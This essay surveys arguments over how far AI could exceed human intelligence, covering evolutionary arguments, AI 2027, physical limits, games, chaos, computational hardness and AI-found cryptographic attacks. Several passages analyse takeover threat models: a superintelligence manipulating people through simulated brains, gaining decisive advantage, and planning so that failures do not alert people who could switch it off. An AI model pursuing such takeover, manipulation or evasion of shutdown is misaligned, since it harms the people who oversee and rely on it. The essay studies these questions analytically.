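One example also doesn't contradict the claim that such tasks are relatively few, but there are now more examples. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic found with its model Claude, and thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that AI systems found in widely used software. The proof confers little power over anyone, but a vulnerability can let an attacker into a bank or a power station. So at least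 one task that confers power, finding vulnerabilities, had considerable room for improvement over what trained people had achieved.

### Are people already universal learners?

In 2022 DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, suggested that the median human mind may be closer in kind to the best mind possible with limited resources than to a honeybee's.

The argument borrows an idea from the theory of computing. Even a very simple computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Once a computer reaches that threshold, improvements can make it faster or give it more memory, but they don't expand what it can compute in principle. DragonGod thinks people have crossed a similar threshold as learners. An ant's nervous system might also be able to run any program in principle, but nobody can teach an ant to do so. Some ideas are too large for people to hold in their heads, but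 external tools can make up for that, as Chollet also argues.

If so, a superintelligence would think faster, remember more and do many things at once, but could not understand anything that people never could. *the super is in the equipment not the intelligence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, makes the similar point that a dragster is much faster than a bicycle but works by the same physics. DragonGod also doubted how much the extra speed would help, since in many problems the number of possibilities to search multiplies with every step. If each move in a game allows ten replies, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three moves further ahead.

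Other users attacked the idea of a threshold. One asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 was a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90, and asked exactly where universality began. Another asked which part of the argument a chimpanzee could not have made about an ant. DragonGod would answer that chimpanzees lack the language and abstraction that make people universal learners, but a chimpanzee could not have known it lacked them.

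Even if there is a threshold, being able to do a task eventually is often no use, because the result is needed sooner. A person who did one step of arithmetic a second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years for a billion steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. DragonGod came to accept that an AI able to follow many lines of thought at once might solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would take human mathematicians centuries, but still doubted that it would solve any that people never could.

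If DragonGod is right, people could eventually understand anything a superintelligence discovered. That would be reassuring for science, but it would matter much less in a war or a market, where the faster side may win before the slower one understands what happened. The argument therefore does little to support Narayanan and Kapoor, unless they are also right that speed rarely matters.

### Limits outside the machine

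By November 2026, the case for this view relied less on claims about what AI could not do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they thought the pace of its effects would depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. None of the four theses that define their outlook requires a ceiling on AI's performance at any task.

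More intelligence might also soon stop helping because some steps in a task stay slow. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. An AI that made discovery ten times as fast would cut the total from 12 years to 8.4, and even instant discovery would cut it only to 8.

Intelligence could still help in other ways. If one in ten candidate drugs now passes its trials, and an AI could raise that to five in ten by designing better candidates, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs. Kapoor and colleagues also leave room for the trials themselves to change. They ask what prevents computer simulation from replacing some of the testing, and how regulators could work differently.

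They also became more open to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it, because they thought an AI could not overcome outside limits by improving its own design. A year later, Kapoor and colleagues were planning regular tests of how close it was. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and they see a growing gap between these and open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers produced by leading AI agents.

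Williams is broadly sympathetic to this kind of scepticism and names Narayanan as a responsible sceptic. But he thinks such arguments show at most that change will be slower and less extreme than believers in imminent superintelligence expect. He finds none of them conclusive, and thinks the best of them give no reason to doubt the direction in which AI is heading.

Whether the outside limits would hold against a superintelligence depends partly on how persuasive it is. Alexander and colleagues expect AI companies with a superintelligence to use it against other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If AI is no better than a good lobbyist at persuading officials, regulation will slow it much as it slows everyone else. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only attempts to persuade people to act against their own interests, and an official might gain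 a lot from approving a drug sooner.

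## The view that the ceiling is far above us and the failures will not matter

People who expect a fast takeoff mostly accept that some tasks have ceilings. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss such limits in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that capabilities can hit bottlenecks and plateaus, and that more intelligence may not always bring more power, but they see no reason why the limits should fall close to human level. They point out that human intelligence has many limits too, and it still put people on the Moon.

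People who hold this view claim both that AI could become far more capable than humans and that its remaining failures will not matter. Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might far surpass people at most tasks and still lack the one skill it needed, or it might be only slightly better than people and still win.

### A brain just good enough

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution made hominids cleverer over millions of years. Farming, writing and science then followed within about 10,000 years, which left evolution little time to improve the brain further. If civilisation began almost as soon as a species was intelligent enough to start one, then humans are near the minimum intelligence required. It would be a strange coincidence if that minimum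 were also close to the maximum possible.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the fossil record shows no sign of steeply diminishing returns. If each gain in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* did from *Australopithecus*. It did not, though Yudkowsky calls this comparison very oversimplified. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the improvement did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware.

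Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total in humans. When a mutation made hominid brains more efficient, they could have shrunk and done the same amount of thinking with less energy. They grew instead, so the extra thinking must have been worth the energy. But that growth did not continue. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and Yudkowsky accepts that there has been no strong recent pressure for larger ones. Evolution also selects for surviving children, not scientific discoveries. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

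A more serious objection is that much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from language, which lets people build on what others have learned. If language was a threshold that a species crosses only once, a better brain might never again bring such a large gain. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly everything that such thresholds offer. For example, AIs could copy whole skills from one another, which people cannot do by talking. He also gives the counterargument that going from no sharing of knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to perfect sharing.

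The evolutionary argument makes it unlikely that the ceiling is exactly at human level, but neither the argument nor the fossils can settle how much higher it is.

### What machines can have and brains cannot

A human brain has to pass through a birth canal, run on about 20 watts and work with slow cells. A data centre has none of these limits. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* cites Bostrom's figures of about 200 signals a second for a neuron and 2 billion cycles a second for a microprocessor, a ten-million-fold difference.

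This does not mean an AI would think ten million times as fast. The brain does a great many things at once, and a large language model may need hundreds of billions of operations to produce a single word. The machine's clearest advantage is in long chains of steps that must happen in order. Since neurons fire roughly 100 times a second, a person can get through only about 100 such steps in that time. Yudkowsky calculates that a 2013 processor could do about 10¹⁴ of them in a day.

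Copying an AI could add ability even if each copy thought no better than the original. A company that trained one excellent AI engineer could run 100,000 of them, whereas an exceptional person like Einstein can't be copied. Yudkowsky compares this with how people combine their abilities, citing a 1999 internet chess game between Kasparov and "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Together they played far better than their best individual members could have, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky concludes that people pool their thinking inefficiently and that AIs would probably do it better.

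Copies of one AI would tend to make the same mistakes, unlike the members of a crowd. Suppose 101 advisers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all make identical errors, the majority will be right only 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single adviser.

Faster thinking is also less useful when researchers have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky says that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. But he notes that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, which suggests that equipment is not what holds most research back. This is only partly convincing, because the people who go home also do the physical work, and a faster mind would still need that work done.

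AI 2027, the scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, relies heavily on running many copies of an AI at high speed. By September 2027 in the scenario, a leading company has an AI that is better at AI research than any human, and runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, which provides the thinking time of 15 million researchers. But the company's algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, because the copies must wait for computing power to run their experiments.

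So the scenario already assumes steep diminishing returns, but its takeoff is still fast. At 50 times the normal pace, roughly a year of progress happens every week. The scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, which was still in the future as of December 2026.

### How far away the physical limits are

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, which describes it as a rough note, tries to estimate how much AI can improve. It measures progress in "effective compute", computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does software that needs half as many operations for the same result.

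The software estimate starts from the human brain. Forethought estimated that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations, or about 30 years at 10¹⁵ operations a second. It assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10²⁹ operations. If an operation in the model were as useful as one in a brain, software could become 100,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning.

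Forethought expects that software can go well beyond that, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and the brain did not evolve for academic learning. It estimates a further gain of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times, for a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, and takes the middle of that range.

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, restricts conventional chips to about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If each operation required ten erasures, a perfect conventional chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ in 2025. Chips that avoided erasing information might do even better.

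| Source of improvement | Calculation | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10⁵ to match human learning, then 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ beyond it | About 10¹² times |
| Chip design | 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, divided by 10¹³ | About 10⁶ times |
| Number of chips, using energy on Earth | 100 times AI's share of electricity, multiplied by 3,000 times the energy supply | About 10⁵ times |
| Number of chips, using all the sun's output | A further 10⁹ times | About 10¹⁴ times |

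Multiplying the gains from software, chip design and energy on Earth gives about 10²³. Using all the sun's output raises this to about 10³². The software figure is the least certain, since its range spans a factor of a million and rests largely on judgement.

Even if the figures are right, they measure the inputs to an AI rather than its abilities. Forethought estimated the size of GPT-6 by assuming that the jump from GPT-4 would match the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a roughly 5,000-fold increase in training computation. A 10¹²-fold improvement is only a little more than three such jumps. Better software also contributed to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so the number of comparable jumps may be lower.

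Three more jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could still make AI far more capable. GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 could pass many professional exams. But "three more jumps" sounds much less like omnipotence than "a trillion times", and we cannot work out from physics how much ability each jump would add.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains the best-known picture of how far intelligence could extend above the human level. He writes that in everyday life people imagine a scale of intelligence that runs from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer scale, which places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and continues far to the right. When Yudkowsky showed this diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas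 Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be much further to the right.

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot and Einstein so close together because their brains have nearly the same design, with all the same parts. A chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. But a small difference in design can produce a large difference in performance. A chess beginner might have an Elo rating of 500, the best human players are rated around 2,850, and the strongest programs are at about 3,600 on their own rating lists, so the range among people is about three times the gap between the best player and the best program. The comparison is imperfect, because people and programs seldom play each other and frequent draws near perfect play compress the top of the scale. Still, Hofstadter's version of the diagram seems more accurate for chess.

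Many readers took the diagram to mean that AI would pass through the human range very quickly. Alexander once illustrated a sudden takeoff with an AI that was as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February had proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun building a ring around the sun. Language models instead spent years being better than most people at some tasks and worse at others.

In 2025 Yudkowsky replied to a critic who called the tiny gap in the diagram completely wrong. "I agree that I underestimated this distance," he wrote, "at least partially out of youthful idealism." He said that crossing the gap had so far taken about five years, less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably not reached the village idiot's level until GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He had also won a bet that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad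 by 2025.

When others asked what he was conceding, Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He kept his claim that there is far more room above that level, and said he had not thought anyone was discussing "the vastness of the space above".

Later events make even the concession harder to judge. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the result that Williams mentions. If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, then in mathematics it took about two years to go from that level to the proof. But Kapoor and colleagues found that expert reviewers were still rejecting research papers by leading AI agents in 2026, so there is no single date on which AI crossed the human range.

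The slow crossing may also reflect how people build these systems. Language models learn from human writing, which takes them quickly to a roughly human level. There is much less writing by people as capable as Einstein, and none by anyone far beyond him. If this is the reason, systems trained another way might cross the human range much faster. Or that range may simply be wide, as the chess ratings suggest. Neither explanation gives much evidence about how far AI could go after passing the best people.

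### What chess and Go show

Machines have most clearly gone well past people in games. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, traces the progress from Deep Blue to AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind then built AlphaZero, which used one general method to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. These results show that the best people are not always close to the ceiling.

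Chess and Go give less support to the idea that machines far surpass people as soon as they can compete with them. An introductory essay from MIRI said that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms people at it immediately or very soon afterwards. Critics on LessWrong objected that this had rarely happened. Chess programs could compete with ordinary human players by the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become clearly superhuman. In Go, the same change took about eight years, from competent programs in 2009 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. A defender of the essay agreed that the wording was exaggerated and suggested "within just a handful of years" instead.

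Yudkowsky emphasises how little time AlphaGo Zero spent at the level of human players. It started with no human games to learn from and overtook earlier versions within three days of training. By an estimate he has quoted from memory, it was at human level for only about half an hour of that time.

The eight years include the time people needed to invent the method, while the half hour covers only running a finished one. AI in general could cross the human range as fast as AlphaGo Zero did only if somebody already had a method that could take it the whole way. Otherwise, the AI would have to invent the missing methods itself, and the half hour does not measure how long that would take.

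Even a few years' delay could matter a great deal. The critics argued that people could use the time to study AIs of roughly human ability, look for dangerous behaviour and put the AIs to work on safety. One critic thought a three-year delay would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

The headroom in games may also fail to carry over to tasks that a program cannot practise by playing against itself. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* draws on research into human experts to explain why quick, clear feedback matters. Chess masters, weather forecasters and accountants become reliably good at their work because they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts often do not become reliably good, even after long experience.

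Parole officers may be poor at predicting who will reoffend because they rarely learn how their decisions turned out. If so, there may be plenty of room to do better, but an AI would lack the same feedback unless someone collected it. Even perfect records may not be enough for accurate predictions, because much of what determines whether someone reoffends may happen after the hearing. Sotala concludes that limits on prediction are real but that nothing shows people are near them, and that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

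Superhuman play also does not rule out embarrassing failures. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs, in 14 games out of 15. He used a strategy that researchers had found by having another program search for KataGo's weaknesses. He slowly surrounded a large group of KataGo's stones, which a competent human player would have noticed. KataGo was far better than Pelrine at ordinary Go, but he could steer the games into positions it handled badly.

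### Only the problems that matter

The main reply to the sceptics is that an AI only has to solve the problems its aims require. Heninger and Johnson showed that nobody can predict the weather months ahead, but people cope by building roofs. One of their readers pointed out that an expert pinball player does something similar, keeping the ball where the flippers can control it and away from the parts of the table where its path is unpredictable. Another reader suggested that a superintelligence would make plans that do not depend on predicting unpredictable events.

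A ceiling on one task stops an AI from reaching a goal only if every workable plan for that goal includes the task. For example, no AI can predict whether it will rain during a company's outdoor concert six months away. But if the company's goal is a successful concert, the AI can book an indoor hall instead.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* that a superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage by being far better than people in only one or two respects. They also argue in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that anyone can predict that Stockfish, a leading chess program, will beat them, even though they would have to play as well as it does to predict its moves. Similarly, someone might be unable to say how a superintelligence would get what it wanted and still be confident that it would.

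Confidence in Stockfish comes from its record and from the rules, which give both players equal armies. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, objects that luck or a small asymmetry often lets an ordinary person beat a superhuman system, and that many real problems have no clever shortcut for a better mind to find. Ord pointed out that even a perfect chess player loses from a bad enough starting position. An AI trying to get its way in the world might start with a similar handicap, since people would control the electricity, the factories and the law.

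Nobody can list in advance all the problems an AI will have to solve to achieve an aim. In a scenario from Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, an AI works out how to predict the shapes of proteins, orders custom proteins by email and uses them to build tiny factories. He thought it plausible that if pure thought could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would follow very soon. AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem for single proteins in 2020, but no such factories existed by the end of 2026. This does not refute the scenario, because Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence using the result, while AlphaFold does little except predict structures. But it shows that a problem that looked like the main obstacle can be one of many.

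A plan with many steps also needs each step to be very reliable. If it has 20 steps and each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, the whole plan succeeds only about 36 per cent of the time. If the AI can notice each failure and retry that step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 95 per cent. The remaining failures therefore matter much less when an AI can recover from them than when the first mistake alerts people who can switch it off.

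The reply works best for broad aims such as gaining money or influence, which an AI could pursue in many ways. It is weaker when the aim is to solve a particular problem. A company that cannot forecast the rain can move its concert indoors, but someone who wants a cure for Alzheimer's disease cannot switch to an easier problem. If some step towards that cure has a low ceiling, it will hold back even an AI that could outwit every government.

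## What chaos and computational hardness prove

For a few tasks, people can calculate a ceiling instead of guessing at one. Chaos theory provides ceilings for prediction, and the theory of computation provides them for problem-solving. These results apply to any mind, however intelligent, but they are easy to overstate.

### Why precision buys so little time

A system is chaotic if small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at *e* and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it is *e* × 2^(*t*/*d*). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest tolerable size, *E*, which happens after

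*T* = *d* × log₂(*E* / *e*) days.

The logarithm is the number of doublings it takes to get from *e* to *E*. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days and the forecast is useful for ten days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would allow about ten more doublings, so the forecast would stay useful about 20 days longer. Adding another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, to a million times the original precision.

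In a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson used this relationship to answer the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that nothing would be uncertain to an intellect that knew every force and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. They reply that no intellect could have measurements that good. Every instrument has limited precision, and heat and quantum effects disturb things at very small scales. A superintelligence might use the same instruments to estimate the atmosphere's present state more accurately than people can, but halving the initial error by any means adds only one doubling time to the forecast.

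For the weather, even this formula may overstate the benefit of better measurement, because smaller errors may grow faster. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. Errors in small, fast motions of the air grow quickly and then spread to larger motions. Suppose that halving the error adds one day to a forecast, the next halving adds half a day, the one after that a quarter, and so on. Then no improvement in measurement could add more than two days in total.

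### Pinball, prediction and control

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, considers a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the others. Two balls on almost the same path hit a disk's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in slightly different directions and drift apart on the way to the next disk. With these dimensions, the gap between them grows at least fivefold with each bounce.

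If the uncertainty in the ball's position starts at the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, it grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces. By then nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Better engineering could not remove this limit, because fixing the ball's position more finely than an atom's width would make its velocity less certain. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces. Placing it a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, would add only eight or nine more.

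Heninger concludes that chaos also puts a ceiling on a player's skill, because nobody can plan reliably around events they cannot predict. Several LessWrong commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* rejected this step. One asked whether the conclusion would have been different if the limit had been 13 bounces, or 1,200. Another quoted a remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. Heninger had already noted that they do this by keeping the ball away from the disks.

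A player with better equipment would not even need to avoid the disks. Suppose a machine could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring it back to within a millimetre of the intended path. The error would grow to about five millimetres by the next bounce, when the machine would correct it again. It could keep the ball between the disks indefinitely without predicting more than one bounce ahead. One of the replies gives fusion reactors as a real example. The hot gas inside them is extremely chaotic, but control systems hold it in place by reacting very fast, without much intelligence.

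This kind of control requires frequent measurements and enough force to make the corrections, which are easier to arrange for a pinball than for a hurricane. The same reply suggests that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push in the right place can have a huge effect. But choosing the right push requires predicting its effect, which is possible only as far ahead as forecasts work. If disturbances double every two days, a push given ten days in advance grows only 32-fold, so moving a storm by 320 kilometres would take an initial shift of about 10 kilometres.

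Planning often doesn't require detailed predictions. An insurer cannot know which houses will flood in 2040, but can set premiums from how often similar houses flood. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at finding them. They add that the statistics of more complicated systems can themselves change chaotically. If flood rates shifted unpredictably every few years, an insurer would have little basis for setting premiums.

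*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not plan either, yet they build dams and run airlines. To show that a superintelligence could do little better than people, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities in the world, which chaos theory gives no reason to believe.

### How firm the weather limit is

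Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the details of the weather more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later simulations gave limits of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

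Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model trained on past observations. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each with the weather that followed, and gradually adjusted the starting conditions to bring the two closer. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less squared error than the originals. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts were useful for 27.5 days, and they showed some skill until day 33.

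The adjustments were no larger than the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere. So for each date, GraphCast could produce a good forecast for nearly a month from a plausible description of the starting weather. But nobody could have identified that description at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the following month's weather to find it. As the formula suggests, longer forecasts also required more precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers were too coarse for tuning beyond 14 days, so those forecasts needed 64-bit ones.

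The adjustments cut GraphCast's error at four days by 62 per cent, but only by 21 per cent when Vonich and Hakim gave them to another AI model, Pangu-Weather. Much of the adjustments' effect had evidently been to compensate for GraphCast's own faults.

Vonich and Hakim's next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakened the case further. They kept the starting weather fixed and adjusted the model instead, again using what had actually happened. Adjusting about 90,000 of the model's numbers, a quarter of one per cent of the total, again cut the error at ten days by 86 per cent. If adjusting the model works as well as adjusting the starting weather, the improvement doesn't show that the original description of the weather was wrong. A model with enough adjustable numbers can also fit past weather without getting better at predicting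 future weather. Vonich and Hakim now say that possible overfitting of this kind makes them less sure that the 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit.

Another supposed limit on weather forecasting has clearly failed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records, but AI models trained on about 40 years now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The estimate applied only to one method, which is to search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather will follow. A neural network instead learns how one day's weather generally leads to the next, and can apply what it learns from one region to another.

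Findings by Hassanzadeh and colleagues help explain why these models succeed. The models lack the real butterfly effect because their training data leave out the small, fast motions in which errors grow quickest. They learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems, but not the rapid growth of errors. A version of Pangu-Weather that runs in 24-hour steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version that runs in one-hour steps responds more like the real atmosphere to small changes in its starting conditions, but its forecasts are useful for only two days.

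Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors might affect large weather systems less than meteorologists believed. If so, a model could safely ignore them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues show that the models react weakly to small errors because their data is coarse, so this is little evidence of how errors spread in the real atmosphere. The natural limit on forecasting may well be longer than two weeks, but nobody has yet made a month-long forecast of this quality without knowing the outcome.

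### Brains and manipulation

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), an AI Impacts wiki page from the same investigation, explains how this might protect people from manipulation. A superintelligence might simulate someone's brain, try thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. But errors in networks of neurons can grow so quickly that, wherever the brain behaved chaotically, the simulation would stop matching the person after about a second.

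These claims are tentative. Neurons behave chaotically in some conditions and not in others, and chaos is hard to tell from noise in recordings of a whole brain. AI Impacts also accepts that people are often quite predictable. It suggests comparing the argument with the most effective brainwashing people have achieved, but had not yet made that comparison when it wrote the page. It presents the page as a starting point for discussion.

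Even if a faithful simulation is impossible, a manipulator doesn't need one. If one message persuades 30 per cent of people like the target and another persuades 10 per cent, the manipulator can send the first without knowing how any particular person will respond. It can also watch the reaction and change its approach, like the machine that corrects the pinball after every bounce. Chaos is a better argument against stories in which an AI makes a single remark that alters someone's tone of voice, having foreseen the long chain of events that leads from there to disaster. AI Impacts itself doubts that people with narrow AI tools could compete successfully with a superintelligence.

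### The travelling salesman

Computational hardness limits a mind even when it has all the information it needs. The standard example is a travelling salesman who wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns home. For *n* cities, there are (*n* − 1)!/2 routes, where (*n* − 1)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n* − 1. Ten cities have 181,440 routes, and 20 cities have about 61 million billion.

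A computer that checked a billion routes a second could check every route through ten cities in less than a thousandth of a second, but would need nearly two years for 20 cities. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only 22 cities in that time. As with chaos, an enormous increase in resources improves performance only slightly.

But counting the routes does not prove that the problem is hard, because better methods can rule out most routes without checking them. Computer scientists measure difficulty by how running time grows with the size of a problem, *n*. They call a method fast if this time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. When *n* doubles from 50 to 100, a time proportional to *n*³ becomes eight times as long, while a time proportional to 2ⁿ becomes about a million billion times as long.

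The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve. NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution, such as a route that someone says is under 1,000 kilometres. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, as are many problems in scheduling and planning. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different. If they are right, no mind will ever have a fast method that finds the shortest route in every case.

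### Why hard problems may not hold an AI back

Some critics of fast takeoff, including the writer Ramez Naam, argue that if most interesting problems are this hard, a much better AI will solve only slightly larger versions of them. They conclude that it will gain only slightly more than people do and that its arrival will change little. Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that almost every step in this argument is doubtful.

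NP-hardness concerns methods that must solve every case of a problem, and everyday cases are often much easier than the worst ones. According to Gwern, people have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. Another NP-hard problem is to set variables to true or false so that they satisfy a long list of conditions. A planning program solved a case with nearly 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds.

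Finding an answer close to the best often takes much less computation than finding the best one. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, researchers found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible length. On a journey of 10,000 kilometres, that would be a detour of less than 5 kilometres. An AI can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow barcodes on the floor.

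Finally, Gwern argues that a small advantage can have large consequences in a contest. Suppose a delivery company spends £97 of every £100 it earns. If better routes reduce its costs by £1, its profit rises by a third, from £3 to £4, and it can undercut its rivals. Advantages also build up over repeated contests. Gwern estimates that a chess program that beats the best human player in 94 per cent of games would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues similarly that robots taking over the world would need only better rough methods than people have, not fast methods for every problem in NP.

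This is a strong reply to the claim that hardness would keep AI near human level, but hardness can still matter. A reader of *Complexity No Bar to AI* on LessWrong argued that complexity theory remains a decent guide to which tasks are difficult, especially when it measures the difficulty of finding approximate answers in typical cases. For some problems, such as finding the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another, even a rough answer is NP-hard to find. A small advantage over rivals is also little help to someone who needs to know the exact behaviour of a complicated molecule, because there is no opponent to beat.

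### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Some limits on computation have been mathematically proven. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program either way, so it cannot exist. Problems of this kind are called "undecidable", and no increase in intelligence or computing power will change that.

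Rice's theorem extends this result to nearly every question about what a program does. It rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular ones. For example, a program that prints the date and then ends will certainly stop. Raye therefore goes too far in *Universal Limits on Intelligence* when he infers that a superintelligence could find out what another one would do only by simulating it, which would take at least as much computation as running the original. Two AIs that wanted to trust each other could use only designs whose behaviour they could prove.

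Raye is more careful about NP-hard problems, and says only that they limit every possible reasoner if P and NP are different. The belief that P and NP are different rests largely on many people having failed to find a fast way to solve such problems. A superintelligence might find one, though it could not overturn Turing's proof.

Limits from chaos fall in between. The fivefold growth in the pinball example follows from geometry, but only for an ideal table with no friction and no one correcting the ball. For the atmosphere, scientists have to use observations and models to estimate how fast errors grow and therefore when forecasts fail.

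### Cryptography as a test case

Cryptography is a good test of conjectured limits because attackers have strong reasons to look for ways around them. Gwern's replies also help an attacker less here than in most areas. Code designers want typical messages to be hard to read, not just the worst cases, and a nearly correct key will not decode a message. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not show that any particular code is secure, since a problem can be hard in a few cases and easy in most.

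One kind of code has been proved unbreakable. If two people share a random key as long as their message and use it only once, the coded text reveals nothing about the message except its length. Five coded letters could stand for HELLO, LATER or any other five letters, depending on the key, and every key is equally likely, so even a superintelligence couldn't tell from the coded text alone which message was sent. But the two people must first exchange the key in secret, which makes the method impractical for most uses of the internet.

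Internet security relies on problems that people believe to be hard. In the widely used RSA system, for example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an attacker would have to recover them from the product. Nobody has proved that recovering them must be slow. Cryptographers trust such systems because many capable people have tried and failed to break them, but a more capable attacker could succeed.

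AI began to do this in 2026. In July, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Neither attack affected any system in use at the time. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check, because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover keys within hours. The improvement in the AES attack was harder to verify.

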